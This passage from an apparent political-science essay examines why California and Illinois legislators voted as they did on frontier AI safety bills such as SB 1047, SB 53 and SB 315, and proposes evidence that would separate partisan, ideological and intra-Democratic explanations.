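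California's election rules give Democrats some room to differ from one another. The top two primary candidates advance to the November election regardless of party, so two Democrats can face each other and compete for votes from outside their party. In *Publications*, Shor summarizes a 2018 study with Eric McGhee that found some evidence of more moderate voting in California after the state adopted this system. New district lines and term limits may explain part of that shift, and the study does not concern AI.

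This argument has limits, because even on SB 1047 the difference between the parties was much larger than the split among Democrats. The governor's veto was one person's decision, so it does not show what other Democrats thought.

But the argument is compatible with ordinary Republican opposition. Republicans account for most of the partisan difference in the votes, but there is strong evidence that disagreement among Democrats had more effect on the law.

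### Evidence that would separate the explanations

For comparison, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. It requires yearly outside audits of large frontier developers, the kind of requirement SB 53 had dropped. The bill passed the Illinois House unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The website Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) gives the tallies as 110–0 and 52–5.

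Those votes count against the idea that AI safety had become a Democratic cause nationwide. They also seem to count against ordinary opposition to regulation as an explanation, since Republicans accepted a stricter law than California's. But Illinois Republicans are much closer to the center than California Republicans. Their median ideology score was about 0.55 in 2020, compared with 1.3 in California, according to Shor and McCarty's charts. If ideology explains the votes, we would expect less resistance in Illinois.

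How the bill was written may also have mattered. John Curran, the Republican leader in the Illinois Senate, complained in committee that nothing in the bill stopped his next-door neighbor from working as an auditor, Capitol News Illinois reported. Later amendments clarified who could do the audits, partly in response to Senate Republicans, according to another Capitol News Illinois story. If James Gallagher was right that Democrats in Sacramento write bills without Republicans, part of California's party gap reflects how the majority treats the minority. The Illinois vote is not a conclusive test of this, because Democrats control that legislature too and Republicans there could not have stopped the bill.

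Votes in closely divided or Republican chambers would be more informative, because Republican votes there can decide the result. The explanations predict different things:

| Evidence | Partisan coding | Ordinary opposition to regulation | Division among Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light and heavy bills in a closely divided chamber | The parties split on both | Republicans mainly oppose the heavy one | Democrats split on the heavy one |
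| Similar bills by a Republican and a Democrat | Republicans prefer the Republican's bill | The author makes little difference | No clear prediction |
| Members with similar ideology scores but different parties | They vote differently | They vote alike | Differences among Democrats predict their votes |

In a roll, some members of the majority party help pass a bill that most of their party colleagues oppose. Their votes affect the outcome, so they are hard to dismiss as symbolic. Shor and Kistner's figures suggest that such votes would be easier to find under Republican majorities. In Republican chambers, 5.8 percent of bills sponsored only by Democrats ended in a roll, compared with 1.2 percent of Republican-sponsored bills in Democratic chambers. Republican votes of this kind for a frontier AI bill would be better evidence of sincere support than any Republican aye in Sacramento.

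With enough states, researchers could also test all the explanations together. Shor's 2018 study of state votes on carrying out the Affordable Care Act, the federal health insurance law, is a good model. He compared legislators' ideology, their party and public opinion as predictors of votes. Ideology was by far the most important predictor, even on a law closely identified with a Democratic president, though its influence varied from bill to bill.

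The same test would not work well in California alone, because its Democrats and Republicans are so far apart that party and ideology are almost the same variable. The test has to include states like Illinois, where Republicans are more moderate, as well as states where they are not.

Researchers could confidentially survey the nine Republicans and five Democrats with no recorded vote on SB 53 about whether they had wanted it to pass. The Senate's journal should name the 29 senators who voted to accept the final text. If several are Republicans, the case for partisan coding would be considerably weaker, because it relies on the inference that nearly all the party's senators stopped supporting the bill.
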